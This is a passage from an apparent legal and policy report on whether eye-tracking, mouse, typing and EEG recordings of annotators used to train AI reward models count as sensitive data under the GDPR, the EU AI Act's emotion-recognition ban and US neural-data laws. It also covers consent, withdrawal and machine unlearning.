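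Regulators have tried to take a middle position. In its video guidelines, the EDPB advises that footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but that Article 9 applies if the controller processes the footage to deduce sensitive traits. In its 2021 guidelines on social media targeting, it says that a record of a single visit to a place often visited by people of a particular religion isn't normally sensitive by itself, but can become so through its context, its purpose or its combination with other data. The ICO has advised organisations to ask whether they can make the inference with reasonable certainty or are making it deliberately. However, both sets of EDPB guidelines predate the three judgments, and the Court's view takes precedence over a regulator's.

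None of the judgments settles whether a weak statistical pattern "reveals" anything. In each, an ordinary person could draw the conclusion from a single fact: the name of a partner, a visit to a website or an order for a medicine. Detecting dyslexia from gaze takes a trained model, and when both the readers and the text are new, the people EyeBench's best model flags are only about twice as likely as average to have dyslexia. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court accepted a "certain degree of probability" but did not say how much is enough. A customer who orders a medicine probably needs it, so applying the judgment to a reader flagged by such a model would extend it considerably.

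The content of the text provides a stronger argument. If a reader returns several times to a paragraph about pregnancy or a political party, and the team stores the text with the gaze, the record looks much like the browsing data in *Meta Platforms* and can be interpreted without a model. But IFLLM's workers were paid to ask about their topics, so their interest reveals less about them than a pharmacy order reveals about a customer. When ordinary chatbot users ask about their own symptoms, their typed questions may be health data even before anyone records their gaze.

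The safest course is to treat a recording as special category data if the team can link it to text about a sensitive subject, or if published research shows that the same kind of sensor can detect a health condition in similar circumstances. There is a good argument that a low-rate mouse log on neutral, assigned topics falls outside Article 9, but the team should write down its reasoning. It can strengthen the argument by choosing the topics itself and by storing the total time per answer instead of cursor positions within the answer. The team also has reason to separate sensitive conversations during collection, because under the rule on mixed data in *Meta Platforms*, a few of them could bring a whole dataset under Article 9.

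### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Some of these rules may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In early December 2026, its changes to the GDPR are still only proposals. (The part that delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act is already in force.)

The Commission wanted to add to Article 4(1) that information is not necessarily personal data for one organisation "merely because another entity can identify that natural person" (quoted in the National Law Review). The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that pseudonymised data would then not be personal for an organisation that lacks the means to re-identify the people. This resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which supporters believe the change would write into law. In a statement on their joint opinion of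 February 2026, however, the regulators (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said departed from the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

A leaked draft went further and would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes that data from which someone could only infer the trait would no longer have counted. This change would have largely settled the argument about gaze in developers' favour. The Commission dropped it before publishing the proposal, so the broad reading in the Court's three judgments stands.

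The published proposal instead added two exceptions to Article 9. One allows people to prove their identity with biometric data that remain under their sole control, which is useful for unlocking a phone but not for training a reward model. The other allows the processing of special category data to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it kept the existing definition of personal data. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that part of the Commission's idea returns in a new Article 25a. Under it, coded data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who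 can. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

| Point | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Article 4(1), as the Court interprets it | adds that data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the person | unchanged |
| Coded data held by a recipient | depends on the recipient's realistic means | not personal if the recipient lacks the means | same principle in a new Article 25a, with limits on passing data on |
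| Data that reveal a trait indirectly | can be special category data | no change, after the leaked limit was dropped | no change reported |
| Special category data in AI development | needs one of the existing exceptions | new exception with safeguards | new exception for incidental and residual data only |

The Council's version of the AI exception is narrow. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026), describes it as covering controllers that don't intend to process sensitive data but end up with some anyway. Cornelißen adds that a company that finds such data would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

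This would not help a laboratory that deliberately asks volunteers about their health, and it might not help with gaze either. A team that wants to know only people's preferences can argue that any health information is incidental. But if gaze can reveal dyslexia, that information is spread throughout the recording, so it is hard to call residual. The team could not delete it without deleting much of the data it needs, and if it kept the recordings, it could no longer publish them.

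A separate provision, Article 88bis, would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI without consent. The privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make such processing lawful almost automatically, while Cornelißen reads it as keeping the existing duty to weigh the company's interests against those of the people concerned. On either reading, a legal ground for ordinary personal data doesn't lift the prohibition in Article 9, so how the data is classed would still matter.

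Negotiations on the final text can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Commission's change to the definition of personal data looks unlikely to survive. The Council opposes it, and *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported in July that Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work, does too. The rest is less certain, and campaigners are still trying to influence it. In November 2026 a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). A team that starts recording now should classify its data under the current law and check Article 25a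 again before it shares coded recordings.

### Classifying each kind of data

The classifications below assume that a team keeps each recording with a code or account number and uses it only to train a reward model. They are judgements based on the legal texts and the Court's reasoning, because the Court does not appear to have ruled on any of these signals in this setting. Using any of these signals to recognise people would bring the resulting biometric data under Article 9, and using one to estimate emotions would raise further questions under the AI Act.

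| Data | Personal data? | Biometric data under Article 4(14)? | Special category data under Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam video | Yes, and a recognisable face identifies the person even without a code | Not as stored video; yes once software extracts a face template | Not automatically; yes if someone analyses it for health, origin or beliefs |
| Gaze coordinates | Yes | Arguable for detailed recordings; doubtful for a slow webcam | Disputed; the case is strongest if the team also stores text on a sensitive subject |
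| Pupil size | Yes | Doubtful if recorded alone | Disputed; more likely if combined with the text or used to assess health |
| Mouse paths | Yes | Arguable for fast, detailed logs; doubtful for slow ones | Probably not on neutral topics; possible if they show which sensitive passage someone read or are detailed enough to show a tremor |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Arguable, especially for long texts | Probably not, unless someone analyses it for signs of disease; the typed words need their own assessment |
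| Brain signals | Yes | Arguable | Treat raw recordings as health data |
| Health-screening answers | Yes | No | Yes, as data concerning health |

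## Checking the rules on emotion inference and on neural and biometric data elsewhere

Even if a team's recordings fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR, inferring emotions from them may be illegal. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, movements or other bodily signals. Developers could easily break this ban, because an annotator's satisfaction, frustration or confusion is evidence about the answer on the screen and may show in their face, pupils or typing. Zhang and colleagues' EEG classifier already estimates whether a viewer is satisfied with an image.

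### What counts as emotion recognition

Under Article 3(39) of the AI Act, an AI system is an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to work out people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. Article 3(34) covers personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, whether or not the data can identify the person uniquely. A webcam gaze log may be too coarse to pick one worker out of thousands, but it can still be biometric data if the team stores it with an account number.

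The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, include keystrokes, eye tracking and EEG among behavioural biometrics. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add click patterns, so mouse paths probably qualify too. Written text does not qualify, so Nam and colleagues' analysis of the tone of Google developers' messages would fall outside the definition, even though the developers were employees at work.

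The Commission reads "emotions" broadly. Recital 18 of the Act lists satisfaction as an example, and the guidelines also apply the ban to employees' boredom and students' interest and attention. Neither lists confusion, but it probably counts if boredom does. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. Noting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is.

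The line between emotions and physical states is not always clear. The draft guidelines treat a driver's loss of focus through drowsiness as a physical state, while the guidelines on the ban don't allow schools to infer whether students are paying attention. So although the same camera might detect both tiredness and boredom in annotators, a team has a better legal case for detecting tiredness.

### The ban and its exceptions

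Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so they don't cover training a better chatbot. The Commission interprets both narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. Neither exception allows an employer to monitor general stress levels or look for signs of burnout.

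Consent is not an exception to the ban on inferring emotions either. In the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same article's new ban on AI-generated intimate images doesn't apply if the person shown has explicitly consented. Lawmakers included no such exception in the ban on inferring emotions, so an annotator's consent can't make a banned system lawful.

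### Predicting only which answer someone prefers

Chang and colleagues' random forest uses gaze measures to predict which of two answers a worker prefers. The gaze data in a model like this are probably biometric, so the legal question is whether a preference is an emotion or an intention.

There is a good argument that it is neither. Someone can prefer one answer because it is more accurate, without feeling anything about it. The Commission also accepts that a school may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, because the software doesn't infer emotions.

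But satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions, and the Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Intentions raise another difficulty, because a worker about to click on an answer arguably intends to choose it. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads it as covering intentions too, to keep it consistent with the definition in Article 3(39). Only the Court of Justice can settle whether that reading is right.

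A model that only predicts which of two texts a person will choose probably falls outside the ban. A model that estimates how satisfied a person is with a single answer, as Zhang and colleagues' does, would be much harder to defend if a company used it on its staff. A cautious team should also avoid intermediate features that represent emotions, such as a frustration score that feeds into the prediction.

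### Labelling an employed annotator as frustrated

Suppose a company films its employed annotators as they read. Software labels an annotator as frustrated from their face and typing, and the reward model learns to score the answer they were reading lower. This appears to meet every condition of the ban.

The ban may apply even if the company is judging the answer rather than the annotator. The Commission's draft guidelines describe a similar system for computer games, which tracks players' faces, posture and gaze to find parts of the game that need improvement. The Commission classes it as emotion recognition because it infers excitement, anger and frustration to find those parts. If the players were employed testers, the ban would apply.

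The company might also promise that managers will never see the labels. The guidelines on the ban allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results don't reach human resources and don't affect the working relationship. That example would be a weak basis for recording a whole annotation team, because it concerns training that benefits the person whose emotions the software reads, and the wording of Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception.

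The company could instead let annotators click a button when an answer frustrates them, because the ban covers inferences from biometric data, not what people choose to report.

### Using the same model on crowd workers

The Act doesn't define "workplace", but the Commission interprets it in its guidelines as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by their employer or by an organisation they are affiliated to. This applies whether they are employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers, and the guidelines explicitly mention self-employment. The ban also covers recruitment, so a company couldn't use a frustration detector in a qualification test for annotators.

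On this reading, a website where crowd workers compare answers for pay is a workplace. The ban exists because of the imbalance of power at work, and that imbalance also affects crowd workers who need a high approval rate to get more tasks. One could object that they use their own computers, can decline the next task, and aren't "affiliated" to anyone when they accept a ten-minute task from a stranger. Even so, a company should assume that the ban protects them.

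The EU's directive on platform work may also protect crowd workers. It applies from December 2026, according to the Commission, and Article 7 forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The directive takes effect mainly through national laws. It binds the platform, so a company that recruits through a platform but records workers on its own website may not be directly subject to it.

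The AI Act also leaves a gap for companies outside the EU. It applies to their use of an AI system only if the system's output is for use in the EU. A Californian company might use AI to label workers in Spain as frustrated, and use the labels only in California. If the company then released in Europe a chatbot trained on those labels, it is unclear whether the Act would cover the labelling.

The ban doesn't cover ordinary users at home. But a developer that builds frustration detection into a chatbot could create a legal problem for its business customers, because an employer that uses the feature on its staff breaks the law even if the developer's terms of use forbid that use.

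### Whether alignment work counts as research

The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers AI systems, and their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a frustration classifier to test whether frustration predicts preferences should qualify, whether it records paid volunteers or its own students.

That protection may end if a company later uses the results. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the Act's transparency duties apply if anyone uses a research system's outputs for another purpose. The same reasoning would apply to the ban, so a company that trained a commercial chatbot on the university's frustration labels could not safely rely on the exemption.

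Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system before its release. The frustration classifier is an AI system in its own right, separate from the chatbot. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it first supplies it "for own use" for its intended purpose. The classifier is therefore in service once the company routinely runs it on annotators, even though the company could argue that everything they do is development work on an unreleased chatbot.

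This seems the better reading, since otherwise any company building an AI product could monitor the emotions of the people who work on it. But neither the Act nor the guidelines discusses a classifier used only to help train another model, so a developer could reasonably contest this reading.

The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission gives the example of a city that tests facial recognition in its streets during carnival, which doesn't qualify even though the people it identifies are volunteers. A developer that tests a frustration detector on annotators during their normal work would face the same objection. Where either exemption applies, the GDPR still governs the recordings.

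### Which duties apply in December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the ban, the two definitions or the research exemptions.

It did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover, such as those that read consumers' faces. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.

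This delay did not cover the duty to inform people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required any organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it, though telling them doesn't make a banned use lawful. The Commission's transparency guidelines apply this duty to systems that analyse recordings as well as to live ones. A developer that wants to run an emotion classifier over webcam recordings it already holds would therefore have to contact the people in them first, which may be impossible if it has deleted their contact details.

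### Biometric and neural data in US states

In the US, the state laws closest to this subject apply based on the kind of data a company collects, so a team can break them without inferring any emotions.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Companies need a written release before they collect any of these. Gaze coordinates, mouse paths and brain signals are not on the list, so the law doesn't cover them even if they identify someone.

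The bigger risk in Illinois comes from the camera. Software that estimates gaze from a webcam often has to map points on the face to find the eyes, and a court might regard this as a scan of face geometry. A company could respond that the software ran on the worker's own computer and sent back only screen positions. It could also cite *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that face data count only if they can identify someone. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately. If all 59 workers in IFLLM had lived in Illinois and won, the damages would have totalled between $59,000 and $295,000.

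Colorado passed the first state law on neural data in 2024. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) says the law defines neural data as information that comes from measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. EEG clearly fits that description, but Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) notes that Colorado's definition is limited to data used for identification. A team that uses EEG only to train a reward model would probably fall outside it. A separate Colorado law, in effect since July 2025, covers behavioural patterns that a company can process to identify someone, so it might apply to detailed gaze or mouse recordings.

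California has no such limit on neural data. Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, explains that the state's consumer privacy law protects neural data as "sensitive personal information". But Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) describes this system as opt-out, so a company can generally record first and must respond if people object. California's law also counts typing rhythm as biometric information if a company uses it to establish someone's identity.

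It is less clear whether gaze or mouse movements are neural data, since nerves control the muscles of the eye and hand. But a camera measures where the eye points, not nerve activity. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* notes that California exempts inferred data and Montana exempts non-neural information. Montana's law lists pupil dilation and motor activity as examples of what it excludes. Skin conductance is harder to place, because it reflects the activity of sweat glands, which peripheral nerves control. Connecticut's law largely avoids this problem because it covers only the central nervous system, although it has no explicit exemption for inferred data. Most of the law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025).

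| Law | Gaze coordinates | Mouse paths | Brain signals (EEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, biometric identifiers | No, but the webcam software may scan the face | No | No |
| Colorado, neural data | Probably not | Probably not | Only if used to identify people |
| Colorado, biometric identifiers | Possibly, if detailed enough to identify someone | Possibly, if detailed enough to identify someone | Possibly, if they can identify someone |
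| California, neural data | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Connecticut, neural data | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Montana, neurotechnology data | Probably not | No | Yes |

For annotators, these definitions may matter less than who the laws protect. Colorado and Connecticut put their neural-data rules in general privacy laws that exclude people acting in an employment context, so a paid annotator may have no rights under them. California's law does cover employees and contractors, and Colorado's biometric law covers employees. Law360 reports that Montana's law forbids a business to disclose a person's neural data to their employer without the person's express consent, which would affect a laboratory that records another company's staff.

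Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports that Vermont became the fifth state to pass a law on neural data in 2026, and that a bill in Delaware was awaiting the governor's signature. Illinois may eventually let individuals sue over the misuse of their neural data, as they already can over a face scan. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists two bills there that would allow this.

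## Obtaining consent that is valid

When a recording falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, a private company will usually need the person's explicit consent to use it. Many teams also ask for consent when the data are less sensitive, because asking seems fairest. But consent can be legally invalid for several reasons, even with a signed form. No form can fully solve the problem with gaze data, because people have limited control over where their eyes rest and nobody can tell them what future software will be able to learn from the recording.

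### Three kinds of consent

Ethical consent is an agreement to take part in research. Ethics committees require it to protect people's dignity and integrity, whatever data the researchers collect.

Consent is one of the six legal grounds for processing personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of the person's wishes.

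The ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, requires websites to get consent before they store or read information on someone's computer or phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for.

Ethical consent doesn't automatically count as GDPR consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) note that it often fails to meet the GDPR's conditions, particularly the stricter ones for special category data. Researchers may put both requests on one form if people can tell them apart, but a complex or sensitive project may need two forms. (The EDPB consulted on these guidelines until 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the final wording may differ.)

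Chang and colleagues recruited IFLLM's workers under a protocol approved by an Institutional Review Board, the American equivalent of an ethics committee. Returning workers skipped the questionnaire that contained the consent request, so someone who completed dozens of tasks may have consented only once. During calibration, the site showed workers their own camera image, which at least made clear that the camera was on.

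For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues obtained written informed consent from 26 people, two of whom they later excluded because of poor data. All of them had at least a Master's degree, so they were probably better able than most people to understand the explanation. The researchers also report that none had a neurological or psychiatric history or took medication. A team that collects such health data needs an Article 9 exception even if its gaze recordings don't require one.

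### When a script reads someone's device

In its 2024 guidelines on the scope of the ePrivacy rules, the EDPB treats a script that sends data from a visitor's browser to a server as reading information from the device, even if the device has only just produced it. On that view, IFLLM's method would require device consent for both mouse and gaze positions, although the webcam images never left the worker's computer.

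The law refers to information "already stored" on a device. Under the EDPB's guidelines, information doesn't have to stay in memory for any minimum time to meet that description. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a developer takes a considerable risk if it argues that a pointer's position falls outside the law because it exists only for an instant.

The exception for necessary services is also narrow. A chatbot may need to detect how far someone has scrolled to display the next part of an answer, but displaying it doesn't require keeping a log of the scrolling to train a reward model.

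A team that replaces a webcam with a mouse log, or a mouse log with the time spent on each answer, reduces the risk to people but may still need their consent, because the device consent rule applies even to information that isn't personal data. But the text that someone sends to a chatbot reaches the server anyway, so analysing it there doesn't involve reading anything more from their device. A laboratory that uses its own computer and eye tracker also avoids the rule, because the equipment doesn't belong to the volunteer.

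Accepting a browser's camera prompt isn't valid consent by itself, because the prompt doesn't explain why the website is requesting the camera, how long it will use it or who will receive the results.

The Digital Omnibus could change some of these rules. Cornelißen reports that the Council wants fewer cookie banners but rejects a new duty for browsers.

### Legal grounds other than consent

A company can process ordinary personal data without GDPR consent if it has a legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test:

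1. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a conversational agent can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose just as effectively, the company must use it.
3. The interests and rights of the people recorded must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect the processing.

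Webcam gaze would probably fail the second step on current evidence, since the models in IFLLM improved more without it. Brief totals, such as the time spent on each answer, are more likely to pass. A company can strengthen its case at the third step with safeguards. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the opinion's examples include pseudonymisation and an unconditional right to opt out from the start. Meta relied on legitimate interest when it began training AI on European users' public posts in 2025.

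However, a legitimate interest doesn't remove the need for device consent or lift the prohibition in Article 9. A company that must ask users before its script reads their mouse movements may find it simpler to rely on consent for the training as well.

Article 9(2)(j) allows the use of special category data for scientific research, but only if EU or national law permits it and provides safeguards. The EDPB lists section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act as one such law. Article 89 also requires researchers to protect participants, for example by using anonymised data where possible and pseudonymised data otherwise.

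Product development doesn't become scientific research just because a company calls it that. The EDPB gives six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to do so. In one of its examples, an AI start-up studies bias with a university, undergoes ethical review and publishes the results. This qualifies as research even though the start-up may profit. In another, a retailer analyses its customers' visits for marketing and keeps the results to itself, which does not qualify. A chatbot company that logs gaze only to improve its next release is more like the retailer.

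| Project | Ground for ordinary personal data | Exception for special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Study by a public university | a public-interest task set out in law, or consent | a national research law, or explicit consent |
| Company study that meets the research criteria | legitimate interest or consent | a national research law if it covers the company, or explicit consent |
| Commercial training with paid annotators | consent if they are free to refuse; possibly legitimate interest for limited mouse data | explicit consent |
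| Logging behaviour in a public chatbot | usually consent | explicit consent |

The research rules also affect who can reuse a dataset. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with whatever purpose the data were first collected for, but this presumption doesn't cover research data reused for other purposes. A university could therefore pass reading recordings to another research team more easily than to a company that wants to train a commercial chatbot. Either recipient would still need a legal ground, and an open licence doesn't provide one.

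### Whether people are free to refuse

Consent is valid only if people can refuse or withdraw it without negative consequences. If there is any doubt about this because one side has much more power, the EDPB advises controllers not to rely on consent.

Laboratory volunteers usually meet this condition. An exception might be a student whose lecturer runs the study and will later mark their work. In that case, someone outside the lecturer's team should recruit the volunteers, and the lecturer shouldn't learn who refused.

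Payment doesn't make consent invalid by itself. The EDPB considers compensation for lost earnings normally harmless but is more concerned about payments that form a significant part of someone's regular income. The most active crowd workers in IFLLM completed about 40 tasks each on average, so the money may have been important to some of them. A company can give workers a realistic way to refuse by offering the same task at the same pay without a camera or mouse log. It should also pay workers who stop halfway for the work they have done, and make sure that stopping doesn't damage their approval rate.

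The EDPB considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given in most cases, but its 2020 guidelines on consent give an example where it can be. A film crew wants to record part of an office, and staff who object can work at equivalent desks elsewhere. For annotators, the closest equivalent is an untracked workstation with the same tasks and targets. Managers should not see who uses it. If the company can't arrange this, it should recruit participants from outside.

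Chatbot users should be able to refuse tracking and still use the chatbot. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, consent is suspect if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data. Tracking should also be off until the user turns it on, since the EU Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box doesn't amount to consent.

Consent doesn't excuse collecting more data than the purpose requires. Even if every worker agreed to be filmed, a team would still have to show that its purpose required filming.

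### Making the request specific and explicit

Consent is specific if people agree to a stated purpose and can accept one purpose without accepting the rest. An annotator who reads "improving our services" can't tell whether the company will study their recording, train a model on it or publish it. These uses carry different risks, so the company should ask for consent to each one separately.

For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who is responsible, what data the organisation will collect and why, and that they can withdraw. A volunteer may read this on paper and ask a researcher questions, but a crowd worker has no researcher to ask and loses money by reading slowly. The essential points should therefore fit on one screen, and the company should pay for the time it takes to read them. Employees also need to know whether their managers can see the data. Ordinary users should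 see the request just before tracking starts, because few will remember what they accepted when they opened an account.

People can give ordinary consent through an action such as changing a setting, but explicit consent requires a clear statement. For special category data, they should confirm a sentence that names the sensitive information, whether they are volunteers in EEG caps or users at home.

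### What people can know about their own gaze

People who rate an answer decide what to reveal each time they click, whereas people who agree to gaze tracking decide once, at the start. The tracker then records thousands of eye movements that they barely notice. They can look away from the screen, but they can't read normally without revealing how they read. The recording may later reveal things that no scientist could have predicted at the time of consent.

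One conclusion is that informed consent to gaze tracking is impossible. If people can't know what they are giving away, their agreement is weak evidence of what they would accept if they did. On this view, the law should forbid certain uses even when people have agreed to them.

A more moderate answer is that people consent to purposes, not to everything that someone could learn from their data. A worker can understand "we will use your gaze to predict which answer you prefer, and for nothing else" without knowing every other possible use of gaze data. This answer is persuasive as long as the organisation keeps its promise and controls every copy. It fails once the data are public, because the organisation cannot control what strangers infer. Meaningful consent is therefore hardest to obtain for public release.

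A team should tell people which traits researchers have already predicted from gaze, and how well. Listing health conditions without this detail can frighten people, and mentioning only "behavioural data" tells them too little. For dyslexia, for example, the team should say that software has detected it from laboratory recordings, but with many errors, and that nobody knows whether a webcam would be good enough.

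Giving people control over the recording can compensate a little for gaze being involuntary. A pause button lets them stop recording before they read something private. A replay at the end would show them where the software estimated they looked, and they could then delete the recording for any answer before sending it.

### What people in the US and Germany object to

*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* gives some idea of which details matter to people. The study analysed responses from 504 people in the US and 511 in Germany, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Participants imagined that an app on augmented reality glasses or a smartphone could work out 11 things about them, including stress, depression, a heart condition, identity and sexual preference. They rated their comfort on a five-point scale. The scenarios differed in who would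 receive the data, how long the app would keep it, and whether the use sounded beneficial.

People were generally uncomfortable with the inferences, and most of all with those about sexual preference and identity. The other main findings were:

- They felt more comfortable if the use sounded beneficial, for all 11 traits.
- They were less comfortable if friends or work contacts could see the data than if the data stayed on the device. Storage in the app's cloud made no clear difference, except for sexual preference.
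- Keeping data for a month was no worse than keeping them for a day, but keeping them indefinitely caused more concern for five traits.
- Germans were more concerned than Americans about eight traits. For two of these, activity and stress, the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the countries without adjusting for other factors.
- It made no measurable difference whether the device was a phone or a pair of glasses.

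These answers are about imaginary products, and most participants had never owned augmented reality glasses. The researchers suspected that people in earlier studies had been relaxed about eye tracking because they didn't know what it could reveal. The survey doesn't test this directly, because it had no uninformed group for comparison.

The results still offer lessons for a consent form. The form should let people take part while refusing publication of their data, because publication exposes the data to human readers, which participants disliked. It should also describe benefits plainly, because a flattering description could win agreement without changing what happens to the data. The researchers recommend letting people accept some inferences and refuse others, and telling them both that an inference is possible and how likely it is.

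### Broad consent or repeated requests

A team that collects gaze data may not know which experiments it will run in two years. The GDPR lets researchers ask for broad consent, which covers an area of research instead of a single project. The EDPB gives oncology and criminology as examples, and considers "scientific research" alone too vague. "AI research" would probably also be too vague, but "research on how people read and compare AI-written text" might be narrow enough.

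Broad consent lets researchers check an old result with a new method without tracking down everyone who took part. If they had to ask again, they would lose people who had moved or closed their accounts, and those who remained might differ from the original group. They would also have to keep contact details for years, which makes coded recordings easier to link to names. People who receive constant requests may also stop reading them.

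Broad consent is harder to justify for gaze data than for a questionnaire, because participants can't withhold sensitive information and would be accepting future risks that the researchers themselves can't describe. The organisation also decides whether each new project falls within what people agreed to, even though it has an interest in saying yes. Broad consent is an exception made for scientific research, so a company can't use it to cover whatever products it may develop.

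Staged consent, which the EDPB calls dynamic consent, is a partial solution. People first agree to what the team already plans, and the team asks again for each new project. Staged consent can also be combined with broad consent. In one of the EDPB's examples, patients give broad consent for hospitals to collect their data over five years, and the hospitals ask again if a patient returns after that. An independent ethics committee reviews each project, a website lists all the projects, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter.

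For gaze, a sensible combination would be broad consent for one narrow area of research, with an expiry date. The team should ask again before it:

- tries to infer a new kind of trait
- uses the recordings in a commercial product
- shares them with a new kind of recipient
- publishes more detailed data than people agreed to.

Someone who doesn't reply to a request for new consent has not consented. A crowdsourcing platform may be able to forward the request, so the team needn't store email addresses. After a public release, however, strangers can use the recordings in new projects without asking anyone. A team that has promised to ask participants again should therefore share recordings only with researchers it has approved.

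### Withdrawing before training

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a worker agreed with one click, the company shouldn't require a signed letter to withdraw.

Withdrawal before training is the simplest case:

1. The team stops recording the person and stops using their data.
2. It finds every copy. In a project like IFLLM, this means the position logs, the calibration model, the computed features, the preference labels, the typed questions and any backups or copies held by contractors.
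3. It deletes or anonymises them, unless another legal ground justifies keeping some of them.
4. It confirms to the person that it has done so.

A team cannot delete a participant's recording on request if it can no longer tell which recording is theirs. Destroying the list that links names to codes protects participants' identities but can also end their ability to withdraw. One solution is to give each participant a random withdrawal code and store it with their recording, so they can request deletion without giving their name. If the team plans to remove the codes later, it should announce the date beforehand.

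Article 17(3)(d) allows researchers to refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB regards this as a high threshold. It is easier to meet in a small study where each person's data matters, or in one that follows people over time. A team that may rely on this exception must tell participants at the start, because they could otherwise reasonably expect complete deletion.

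Employees may need an extra safeguard when withdrawing consent. Having to ask a manager leaves them no freer than when they consented, so the request should go to someone with no say over their work. Users need to be able to turn tracking off in the same settings menu where they turned it on.

### Withdrawing after training

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if a company trained a model on a recording with valid consent, that training remains lawful. The company must still delete the recording and leave it out of future training. Whether it must also change the model depends on what the model contains.

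Under the EDPB's opinion on AI models, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. The GDPR no longer applies to a model that is anonymous, but if the model still contains personal data, the company needs a legal ground to keep using it.

Removing a worker's data from a reward model can be easy. IFLLM's random forest learned from only 695 pairs of answers, so the team could delete one worker's pairs, reselect the features and retrain the model with little computation. For larger forests, *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2021) presents a method that rebuilds only the parts of each tree that a deleted record affects.

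This is an example of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, without the cost of training it again from the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a more general method:

1. Divide the training data into separate groups.
2. Train a smaller model on each group, and combine the models' predictions.
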